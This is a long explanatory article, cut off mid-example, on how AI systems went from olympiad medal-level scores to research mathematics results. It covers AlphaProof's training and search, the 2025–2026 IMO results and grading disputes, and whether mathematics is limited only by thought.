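# From AI Olympiad Medals to Research Mathematics: What the Interval Shows About Progress by Thought Alone

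## Olympiads, research mathematics and progress by thinking alone

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school pupils. AI systems first achieved a silver medallist's score on its problems in 2024 and a gold medallist's score in 2025. AI contributions to research mathematics, where people try to prove statements that nobody has proved before, stayed modest through 2025 and came in large numbers in 2026. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

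Many forecasts of rapid scientific progress assume that machines will think faster, more cheaply or better than people. Mathematicians need very little besides thought, so this speed-up should reach mathematics before chemistry or medicine. The length of the delay between the olympiad medals and the research results, and the reasons for it, are therefore evidence about how much thinking can achieve by itself.

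### The olympiad

The first olympiad took place in Romania in 1959, with seven countries. The 2026 contest in Shanghai drew 117 teams and 666 contestants, a record according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). A country may send up to six pupils, all under twenty and not yet at university, and each works alone. Under IMO's *Regulations*, they sit a paper on each of two consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours per paper. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers.

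Participating countries propose the problems and must submit solutions with them. The problems must be new and come from pre-university mathematics, and a jury of team leaders makes the final choice. Every olympiad problem therefore has a complete known solution before any contestant sees it. By custom, problems 1 and 4 are the easiest and problems 3 and 6 the hardest.

Each solution earns between 0 and 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Markers look for a full proof. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, notes that a contestant who finds the right number without proving it gets one point at most. Perfect scores are rare. According to the IMO, in some years only one of the more than 600 contestants, or none, solves every problem.

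About half the contestants win a medal. The jury sets the cut-offs so that gold, silver and bronze are awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, or to about 8, 16 and 24 per cent of the field. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists that year's cut-offs as 29, 23 and 16 points. One British contestant took gold with four complete solutions and one extra point. Three others scored 22, one point short of silver. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI found that four complete solutions had been enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, while the other seven had required five.

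An AI system's score is medal-level if it meets or exceeds the cut-off for human contestants, though the system receives no medal. The cut-off depends on how the contestants did that year, so a gold-level score does not represent the same amount of mathematics every year.

### Research mathematics

A researcher's first job is to choose a question. *Values of problem choice and communication*, a qualitative study of working mathematicians, found that they chose problems based on continuity with their earlier work, their own thinking and abilities, and the values of the mathematical community. They thought a good deal about what colleagues, especially a few locally leading figures, would think of a problem.

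The work then begins, with no guarantee that known methods will be enough. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes it as moving through intuition, false starts and partial computations before becoming a polished proof. The time this takes varies enormously. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University guesses that an expert would need a few months to make a small improvement on a known record. In 1983, Yurii Nesterov asked whether a method for finding the lowest point of a function always reaches it. That question stayed open for 42 years, though nobody worked on it for the whole time.

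Once the author has written up the proof, a journal's editor sends it to referees, other specialists who advise whether to publish it. Referees judge whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich explains in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). According to Klowden and Tao's *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), papers in some fields routinely run past a hundred pages, and referees do not always check them line by line unless the result is very prominent. They rely partly on what Klowden and Tao call "smell", an experienced reader's sense of whether an argument has a sound strategy, formed before checking any single step.

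Refereeing is also slow. On SciRev, a website where authors report their experiences with journals, four accepted papers at one mathematics journal took between 5 and 39 weeks from submission to decision. Four papers are too few for a reliable average, but they suggest the scale. An accepted paper can then wait months more to appear in an issue.

### Models, agents and proof checkers

A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and similar systems answer a question by producing a continuation piece by piece. Developers improve the model further through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

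All of this progress depends on having a way to grade the work. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that the reinforcement learning behind language models' mathematical skill relied heavily on problems with short final answers. A computer can instantly check a number against an answer key, but it can't check a written proof that way.

An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as code and search and deciding after each step what to try next. Developers can run many agents on one task. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 for its Navier–Stokes result, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026).

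Mathematicians normally write natural-language proofs, which combine ordinary mathematical prose with formulas. A person or another model has to read such a proof to know whether it works, and this is harder when an AI wrote it. Klowden and Tao observed in March 2026 that a model's proof could look flawless and still contain a blunder that a human student would have unlearned early, such as treating every odd number as prime. Referees' intuition is tuned to human mistakes, so it may not alert them to such blunders.

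Lean offers a way around the reader. It is a programming language, first released by Leonardo de Moura in 2013, in which one writes both a mathematical statement and its proof. A core program, Lean's kernel, then checks every step. Kontorovich's example of a true but dull theorem takes a single line of Lean:

`example : 17 + 18 = 35 := rfl`

The last three letters mean that the two sides match once the checker computes them. A research proof may need many thousands of lines, most of which rely on a shared library of earlier theorems.

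Formalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into such a language, used to be too laborious for daily use. Klowden and Tao estimated that it took five to ten times as much effort as writing the original proof, and they expected AI to reduce that. Six months later OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes results fully formulated in Lean. A successful check shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what the mathematicians intended and is worth caring about.

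### Fields limited by thought

A field is thought-bound if its pace depends almost entirely on thinking, with little waiting for experiments, materials or other people. Thought-bound acceleration is the speed-up such a field gets when only its thinking becomes faster, cheaper or better.

The idea that fields differ in this way predates language models. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) asks whether an AI that improves AI could set off runaway growth. Yudkowsky accepted, for some sciences, the objection that fast thought is useless without fast instruments. Particle physicists wait for accelerators and astronomers for telescope time, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would just be "twice as frustrated". He put theoretical mathematics at the other extreme, limited only by the thinking speed of its researchers. As a rough test for fields in between, he suggested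 that if a laboratory, unlike an accelerator, closes at night so that its staff can sleep, then brains are probably holding it back more than equipment is.

Yudkowsky cared about the speed of researchers as well as their number because some discoveries build on others and have to come after them. Doubling the number of researchers does not halve the time a chain of such discoveries takes, but doubling each researcher's speed might. Mathematics has many of these chains, since a theorem often needs a lemma that somebody must prove first.

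In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the idea in economic terms. He proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from more intelligence and what holds it back once intelligence is plentiful. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring another pilot. The possible limits he listed were the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expected these to restrict progress heavily at first and less later, as intelligent systems found ways around them.

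Most of that list hardly applies to pure mathematics, which has no cells to grow or measurements to collect. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) contrasts natural scientists, who test their claims by observation and experiment, with mathematicians, who validate theirs by proof. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, adds that the problem, the candidate solutions and the decisive checks can all be held on one computer, so no physical step interrupts the work. Parts of theoretical computer science share this property. Among the old and large sciences, mathematics is the closest real example of a thought-bound field.

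Mathematics is not a pure case of progress by thinking alone. Some proofs need long computations, and searching through millions of cases takes machine time however good the idea behind the search. In 2013 Yudkowsky could still treat computer assistance as a rare exception, but Klowden and Tao describe mathematics as relying on it more and more. Researchers also have to find out what others have already proved, sometimes in obscure places, which can take days before any new thinking starts.

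The larger exception is that other people have to read the results. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of a project in which AI guided proofs about Banach spaces (a kind of infinite-dimensional space), names verifying proofs, rather than producing them, as one of the main bottlenecks. DeBardeleben expects that as AI-written results pile up, the limiting work will be reviewing them, correcting them and absorbing them into the literature. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even with an arbitrarily powerful AI, the capacity of the human mind would remain a bottleneck, because mathematicians will want to understand what the AI has found.

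DeBardeleben himself raises the obvious reply that checking is reasoning too, so capable machines should make it easier. This looks right for correctness, and Lean is the best evidence for it, but no machine can understand a proof for someone. So whether mathematics counts as almost entirely thought-bound depends partly on what one means by progress. If progress means correct proofs, very little besides thought limits it, but if it means theorems that mathematicians understand and can build on, human reading time also limits it.

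### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose that thinking takes up a share *p* of the time a field needs for a piece of work, and that thinking becomes *s* times faster while everything else stays as it was. Take the original time as 1. The part that is not thinking still takes 1 − *p*, and the thinking now takes *p*/*s*. The whole therefore speeds up by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

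Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Amodei imagined AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed, so *s* = 100 is the top of his range. With *p* = 0.95, the new time is 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.0595, and the field moves about 17 times faster. With *p* = 0.5, the new time is 0.505, and the field moves about twice as fast.

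| Share of time that is thinking (*p*) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The last column gives the maximum speedup, 1/(1 − *p*). A field that spends half its time on things other than thought can at most double its pace this way, however fast the machines become. At *s* = 100, raising *p* from 0.95 to 0.99 triples the gain. Probably no one can estimate the thinking share of mathematics to within four percentage points, so the 17 is an illustration rather than a forecast.

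Suppose a result takes 100 weeks, with 95 spent thinking and 5 spent on computation, searching the literature and waiting for readers. If thinking becomes a hundred times faster, it takes about one week, while the other work still takes five. That other work grows from a twentieth of the total time to more than four fifths, so a thought-bound field that speeds up this much is soon limited mainly by tasks other than thinking.

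The formula also rests on the assumption that machines can do all of the thinking counted in *p*, which is the assumption most likely to fail. If 95 per cent of the work is thought but machines can do only half of that thought, the share that speeds up is 0.475, and the gain at *s* = 100 falls from 17 to about 1.9. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives an example from economics. Inverting one large matrix by hand, for a single statistical estimate, would take a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute. Progress in understanding the economy has not sped up by nearly as much, because economists still had their other tasks to do.

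Amdahl's law is too pessimistic in one respect, because it holds the slow part fixed. Jones assumes a research team can move its budget between tasks. In one of his examples, machines account for a third of research spending and then become infinitely productive. Amdahl's law, with *p* = 1/3, gives a gain of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the team can spend the freed third on the remaining tasks, for another factor of 1.5. Mathematicians could likewise shift effort from proving to refereeing. Better thinking might also shrink the slow part directly, for example by replacing a long computation with a short argument.

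The formula also doesn't cover everything people mean by progress, because it describes only the time for one piece of work. A thousand agents working on a thousand separate problems can produce more results without shortening the time each one takes. The formula also leaves out the possibility that each new theorem is harder to find than the last, in which case the gain is largest at the start and then shrinks.

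### What the interval can show

When Yudkowsky wrote, nobody could test any of this on mathematics, because human thought had run at much the same speed for as long as the subject had existed. He left open whether mathematics had advanced at about the pace of other human endeavours or far faster. With AI systems that can prove theorems, the supply and speed of mathematical thinking can change for the first time while the subject stays the same, which makes a test possible.

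Machines could solve five of the six olympiad problems by July 2025, but research mathematics did not take off right away. Quanta Magazine's survey in April 2026 found useful and publishable results but no single world-beating one, and the Navier–Stokes announcement came five months later. This was slower than a simple reading of the formula would predict, since mathematics is nearly all thought.

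The interval between olympiad medals and research results has different implications for thought-bound acceleration depending on its cause. The systems of 2025 may have been unable to come up with the new ideas that research needs, or may have lost their way in arguments much longer than an olympiad solution. Research may also have given them too little feedback on whether a step was right or promising. In each of these cases, the acceleration had to wait until the machines could do the thinking that limits research. Alternatively, the systems may have had the ability earlier, and release, adoption and publication may have delayed the results. In that case, the thinking had sped up sooner than the public record suggests, and the interval reflects the time those other steps took.

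## How AI systems reached silver, gold and full marks at the olympiad

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (25 July 2024) reported the first medal-level score by AI systems. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and some solutions took days. A year later, two language models scored 35 points working from the ordinary problem sheet within the contestants' time limit. In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced that their systems had scored full marks.

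### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. DeepMind published the full method sixteen months after the contest in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares proving a theorem to a single-player game. The position is Lean's current list of assumptions and remaining goals. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the goals, for example by simplifying an equation or applying a known theorem. Lean carries out the move or rejects it. The game ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

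Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score better. A tactic often splits a goal into parts that all need proving, and then only the part with the longest proof counts. Suppose one split leaves parts that need 3 and 8 tactics, and another leaves parts that need 5 and 6. Both total 11, but the position after the first split is worth −8 and the position after the second is worth −6. The scoring therefore favours splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

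A neural network with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes a position and proposes a handful of tactics, along with an estimate of how many steps remain. DeepMind first trained it on about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, of code and mathematical text, leaving out all Lean code so that the network could not have memorized formal proofs of the test problems. DeepMind then trained it on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of theorems. Each example paired a position with the tactic that a human had used there.

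One guess per step would rarely complete a hard proof, so a tree search explores many sequences of tactics. Each pass of the search starts at the original statement and follows promising tactics until it reaches a position it has not yet expanded. The network proposes new tactics there, and the search carries the network's estimate of the remaining steps back up the path. At each position *s*, the search picks the tactic *a* with the highest value of

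Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Q measures how close a proof appears to be. If the proof is expected to take *n* more steps, Q is 0.99 to the power *n* − 1, which gives 1 for a proof one step away and about 0.5 for a proof 70 steps away. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the tactic, and the sum adds up those counts for all the tactics at that position. The second term is therefore larger for tactics the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from pursuing a single idea for ever. The factor c(s) sets the weight of this exploration.

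The symbol π stands for the probability that the network assigns to the tactic, and τ reduces the differences between these probabilities. Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, so even a tactic with a probability of 0.01 gets a factor of 0.98. The probabilities therefore matter mainly because they determine which tactics enter the search.

When a goal has split into parts, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q so that it works first on the part that looks hardest. Proving the easier parts is useless if the hardest one can't be proved.

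### Training on 80 million statements

A chess program can learn by playing itself from the same starting position every time, but a theorem prover needs new statements to prove, and people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind therefore adapted its language model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand as examples. As the collection grew, AlphaProof checked whether new translations were equivalent to the experts'. The translator eventually turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

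Many of these versions were wrong. On a test set of 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60 per cent right at the first attempt. These errors did less harm than one might expect, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement, and possibly an interesting one, that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

During the main training, a scheduling program assigned AlphaProof these statements, to prove half the time and to disprove the other half. It gave priority to statements that AlphaProof solved on some attempts and failed on others, and mostly dropped those that had become routine. Lean checked every result, and the network learned only from the successful proofs and disproofs. As its guesses improved, AlphaProof solved more problems, which provided more training material.

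This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips, for 20 days. Translating the problems took more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the question. Over several rounds, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. A copy of the network then trains on them and on the original problem, using the same reinforcement learning as before, until it finds a proof or uses up its allotted computation. Hubert and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician George Pólya, who advised people stuck on a problem to solve a related one first.

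The team measured the gain on 258 past olympiad problems, excluding geometry. The table shows the percentage AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computing per problem.

| Average computing per problem | All | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 |
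| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 |

Increasing the search from two TPU-minutes to twelve TPU-hours per problem, a factor of 360, raised AlphaProof's success rate by about ten percentage points. Going from 50 to 500 TPU-days added fewer than five. More computing barely helped in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. Even with 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof's success rate there was less than half its rate in algebra with two TPU-minutes. Poor training material may be part of the reason, because the translator was also weakest in combinatorics. It correctly translated only a third of the combinatorics problems in its test, compared with four fifths of the algebra problems.

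### Silver level in 2024

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and finalized all its settings before the 2024 problems came out. For the official attempt, experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One of the two combinatorics problems was so awkward to express in Lean that their attempts to translate it on the first day failed. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic system correctly translated three of the five problems.

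This was real help, though it included no part of a solution. Four of the problems asked contestants to find something, such as all functions with a certain property, and the translators left the answer blank. Gemini proposed 500 answers for each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers for problem 1 and 98 per cent for problem 2, but only 7 per cent for problem 6. AlphaProof then trained on variants of these three problems and found a full proof of each after two to three days. Only five human contestants had solved problem 6. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems, 3 and 5.

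DeepMind gave Problem 4, a geometry problem, to AlphaGeometry 2 because Mathlib had so little olympiad-style geometry that many such problems were hard even to state in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that reasons about geometry using explicit rules. The engine was about a hundred times faster than the one in the first AlphaGeometry, and the language model was trained on roughly ten times as much computer-generated data. Before the contest, AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83 per cent of the olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor.

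The problem asked for a proof that two angles in a figure add up to 180 degrees. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point that the problem does not mention, placed to form a right angle with two corners of the triangle. The new point creates several pairs of similar triangles, and the result follows from them. The system found the proof 19 seconds after receiving the translated problem.

Two mathematicians from outside the company marked the four solutions by the olympiad's rules and gave each full marks. They were Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. Lean had already checked AlphaProof's three proofs step by step, so their correctness was hardly in doubt. The score is less comparable with a pupil's because contestants had nine hours for all six problems, while AlphaProof needed days for one.

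DeepMind also tried the 2024 problems with a system that reasoned in ordinary language and needed no translation. The company reported only that the results "showed great promise".

### Gold level in ordinary language in 2025

This second approach produced the next year's results. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that a Gemini model had solved five of the six problems for 35 points. It worked from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in mathematical prose within the contest's time limit. In Deep Think mode, the model explores several possible solutions in parallel and can combine them before answering. DeepMind had also trained this version on proofs and other multi-step reasoning, and gave it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general advice on olympiad questions.

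OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. According to Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, the model worked under the same time limit, without tools or internet access. Three former olympiad medallists marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score. Wei's colleague Noam Brown described the model as a general reasoning model rather than one built for the olympiad. It could think for hours, whereas OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had thought for seconds.

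Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and missed the sixth, scoring 35, exactly that year's gold cut-off. Dawn (2025) reported this as a win for the humans, since five contestants had full marks and neither model did. The score rose by only one problem from 2024, but the conditions changed much more. The software developer Simon Willison found the new result much more impressive because a single model had done everything in the allotted time, with nobody translating the problems first.

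Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that the graders had found DeepMind's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI's are clipped and repetitive, more like someone thinking aloud. A reader commenting on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* went through both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5. The reader thought OpenAI's proof for problem 4 repeated itself for a long time without making progress, but that all the answers seemed to contain valid proofs that would probably earn full marks.

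### Lean results in 2025

Other companies were still using Lean. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, entered a system called Seed-Prover. It completed four problems in three days and earned partial credit on another, for a silver-level score of 30 points. It finished a fifth problem after the deadline. The American start-up Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved five problems in Lean, a gold-level result. Aristotle drafts an informal argument, breaks it into lemmas and then searches for Lean proofs of them.

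By the end of July 2025, ByteDance's system, which used Lean, had proved the same five problems as the language models, and none of them had solved the sixth. ByteDance's system was slower, however, and because of the deadline it finished one medal grade lower.

### Who graded the 2025 results

DeepMind said that IMO coordinators, who settle the marks at the contest, officially graded and certified its score using the criteria they apply to students. According to The Express Tribune, this was the first year the olympiad coordinated officially with AI developers, and its judges certified the participating developers' results.

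Some of the people who marked the contest disputed this description. *IMO 2025* (2025), by a volunteer who helped set and grade that year's problems, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". The volunteer argued that asking a few individual graders for an opinion is very different from submitting work through a process that the olympiad's problem setters and senior coordinators have endorsed. In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, the writer recalled company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking for marks on the spot. Neither account names the companies.

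Normal coordination is slower. Coordinators follow a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team's leader and consult colleagues, so that similar solutions from different countries get the same mark. The coordinator also said that no formal rules had governed the AI entries. A company could have kept quiet about a bad result, whereas a pupil's score on each problem is published even if it is zero.

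The timing of the announcements was also disputed. The IMO had asked the companies working with it to publish on 28 July. OpenAI was not among them and announced its score soon after the closing ceremony. Brown said that a member of the IMO's board had asked the company only to wait until the ceremony was over. DeepMind announced its result on 21 July, with permission. The volunteer complained that one company had announced its result within an hour of the pupils receiving their medals and had drawn press attention away from them.

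The dispute over grading gives little reason to doubt the proofs. Dolinar publicly confirmed DeepMind's 35 points, and both companies posted their solutions for anyone to check. However, DeepMind's announcement notes that the IMO's review covered only the answers, not the system or the process behind them. The only evidence of the conditions under which the models worked is therefore the companies' own account.

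Those conditions can change what a score means. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles and former gold medallist, illustrated this by imagining changes to the rules for pupils. A team leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, offer hints, let the six work together or submit only the best of their six answers. The leader might also quietly withdraw the team if nobody solved anything. Pupils who would not reliably win bronze under the normal rules might reach gold under some of these.

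Several of Tao's changes match what the companies did. AlphaProof had rewritten questions and days of computing time in 2024, and Deep Think had general hints and parallel attempts in 2025. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* similarly objected that models often produce several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, and that human scores would probably rise too if contestants could do the same. More specific help can matter a good deal. When outsiders first had the public Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the same five problems, they told it to use induction on one and coordinates on another.

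This makes the contest a poor way to rank models against each other or against pupils. It is less of a problem for judging what machines can do in mathematics, because a computer working on a research problem can also make a thousand attempts and keep the best. The important questions in research are how much those attempts cost and whether the system can tell which one is right, and we can learn little about the cost from an olympiad score.

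### Full marks in 2026

Systems kept improving between contests. Google DeepMind (2026) compared the January 2026 version of Deep Think with the one that had reached gold level in July 2025, on olympiad-level problems graded by humans. The newer version scored higher at every amount of computing tested, reaching about 90 per cent. Aletheia, another DeepMind system, scored slightly higher still with less computing.

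The 2026 olympiad ended on 20 July. That week Huawei announced that its system Celia had scored 42 out of 42, and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) announced the same score for its model dots-note-3.0. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, notes that dots-note-3.0 was still in beta testing and was the lightest of three models in its family. Seven human contestants also scored full marks.

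Xiaohongshu described stricter conditions than in 2025. GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the pupils had sat the exam, had to submit within a set time and could not intervene while the model worked. The olympiad's organizers then graded the answers. If this account is accurate, these conditions remove several of the previous year's objections, although a time limit does not restrict how many attempts a company runs in parallel.

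Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four models that had not entered the olympiad, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI. He reported that each scored the same 42 points. This informal test is weaker evidence than a graded entry, but it suggests that the two Chinese results were not a fluke.

The scores of 28, 35 and 42 correspond to four, five and six complete solutions. They are not on a consistent scale because, as the 2025 volunteer pointed out, the content of the exam varies considerably from year to year. Since 42 is the maximum score, the olympiad can also no longer distinguish between the strongest systems.

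### The two routes compared

AlphaProof in 2024 and the language models of 2025 are the clearest examples of the formal and the natural-language route.

| | Lean: AlphaProof, 2024 | Ordinary language: Deep Think and OpenAI's model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Problems that experts translated into Lean | The official problem statements |
| Output | Lean proofs | Proofs in mathematical prose |
| Who checks | Lean, then two mathematicians for the marks | IMO coordinators for Deep Think; three former medallists for OpenAI |
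| Time | Two to three days per problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Compute disclosed | About 180,000 TPU-days for translation and main training; no total for the contest | None |

With Lean, most of the human work is in stating the problem correctly before the proof begins. A computer can then check millions of attempts, which made AlphaProof's training possible. Problems in ordinary language need no such preparation, but a person has to read the proof. The language models of 2025 also used skills that were not specific to olympiad problems. AlphaProof's training was specialized, and Hubert and colleagues thought it was probably beyond the means of most university groups.

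DeepMind eventually disclosed much about AlphaProof, including its search settings and pseudocode, but far less is known about the systems that came after it. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI said in 2025 how large its model was, how many attempts it ran in parallel or how much computing power it used. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate these details. DeepMind's announcement did not include the text of its hints or its collection of solutions, and OpenAI described its new training techniques only as general-purpose.

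Outsiders could not fill these gaps by testing the models themselves. OpenAI said it would release nothing with that level of mathematical ability for several months. DeepMind promised its model to trusted testers first, and Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* points out that the version it then sold to the public was, in Google's word, a "variation" of the one that reached gold level. Xiaohongshu said in July 2026 that it would make dots-note-3.0 openly available "in the near future", but gave no date.

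## What an olympiad medal predicts about research

A score of 35 shows that a system can solve olympiad problems. How much it shows about research depends on how research problems differ from olympiad problems.

| | Olympiad problem | Research problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The setters already have a full solution | Nobody knows it |
| Length of the solution | Short enough to find and write up in an hour or two | One line, hundreds of pages, or no proof at all |
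| Background needed | School-level methods | Any part of mathematics, including parts that nobody has developed yet |
| Statement | Printed on the paper | Often the researcher's own job to find |
| Time | Four and a half hours for three problems | Usually months, sometimes years |

Knowing that a short solution exists helps contestants. A contestant five pages into checking cases can guess that they have missed something and start again, whereas a researcher at the same point can't tell whether a shorter argument exists. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in January 2026 that contest problems also draw on a very constrained set of techniques. A research problem may depend on a result that nobody has proved yet. Litt heard about one such problem in a talk in 2016, made no progress, and solved it in 2024 using a result that other mathematicians had proved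 only in 2023.

Some of the differences favour the researcher. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, note that contestants cannot consult the literature or colleagues. Litt thinks a professional would often take longer over the same contest problem than a good pupil, because professionals fiddle around and lack the contestant's motivation.

### Where the line blurs

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power can never be the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin searched by computer and found that

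27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

A pupil can check this with a pencil. The question had already been stated, and the answer fits on one line and needs no university mathematics. It was still a research problem for nearly two centuries, because nobody knew whether such numbers existed or how far one would have to search. So only the first of the five differences in the table always holds. Research problems typically need long solutions and a lot of background knowledge, but not always.

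Some open problems may be easy but neglected. Litt pointed out that mathematicians specialize so narrowly that perhaps ten people understand the words in a given problem's statement, and none of them may have had time to think about it. He put the open problems that AI had solved by January 2026 at the level of an easy or medium olympiad problem. So an AI system that solves an open problem may not have shown more than olympiad skill. But Litt also warned that judging difficulty from the finished proof invites people to raise their standards after the fact, since a problem looks easier once someone has solved it.

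The distinction between olympiad problems and research is also blurred because setters sometimes take their ideas from research. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI looked at a problem from that year's USAMO, the American national olympiad. The problem is related to Gabriel graphs, a specialist topic, and the setters probably expected no pupil to notice the connection. Several language models did, but it didn't help them enough to solve the problem.

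### The 2025 problems

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the first gold-level scores revealed little about new abilities, because of the problems that happened to come up. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where 5 is very easy by olympiad standards and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Rating | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
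| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious steps |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Working through cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious steps |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof |

An olympiad normally has two hard problems, but this one had a single extremely hard one. Its first five problems were all rated 25 or below, which has happened in only one other contest since 2000, and the sixth was rated 50, a rating only two other problems received in that time. AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30 by May 2025, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. Solving the first five problems could therefore show only incremental progress. Failing the sixth ruled out only extremely fast progress, and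 no problem tested the range in between.

Problem 3, the hardest the models solved, illustrates what "obvious steps" means. It concerns functions *f* on the positive whole numbers for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a), and the task is to find how large f(n) can be compared with n. Setting a and b to n immediately shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Trying prime numbers then shows that, unless f(n) always equals n, every value of f is a power of 2. A little more work gives a maximum of 4n. The models' solutions followed much the same path as Evan Chen's.

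The models' approach to problem 1, the easiest for people, was less human. The problem asks about covering a triangular array of points with straight lines. If the array has at least four points to a side, one of the lines must run along an edge of the triangle. Removing that line and its points leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape, so one can keep shrinking the array until it has three points to a side. Evan Chen's solution makes this reduction in a sentence, while both companies' models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suggests this is probably because they couldn't picture the triangle.

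Problem 6 is easy to state. Someone places rectangular tiles of any size on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares, without overlaps, so that every row and every column keeps exactly one bare square. What is the smallest number of tiles that will do? The natural first try is to leave the diagonal bare and cover the rest with strips, 2,024 above it and 2,024 below, for a total of 4,048. But one can do better, even on a grid of four by four. In this arrangement the dots are bare squares and each letter is one tile:

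```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

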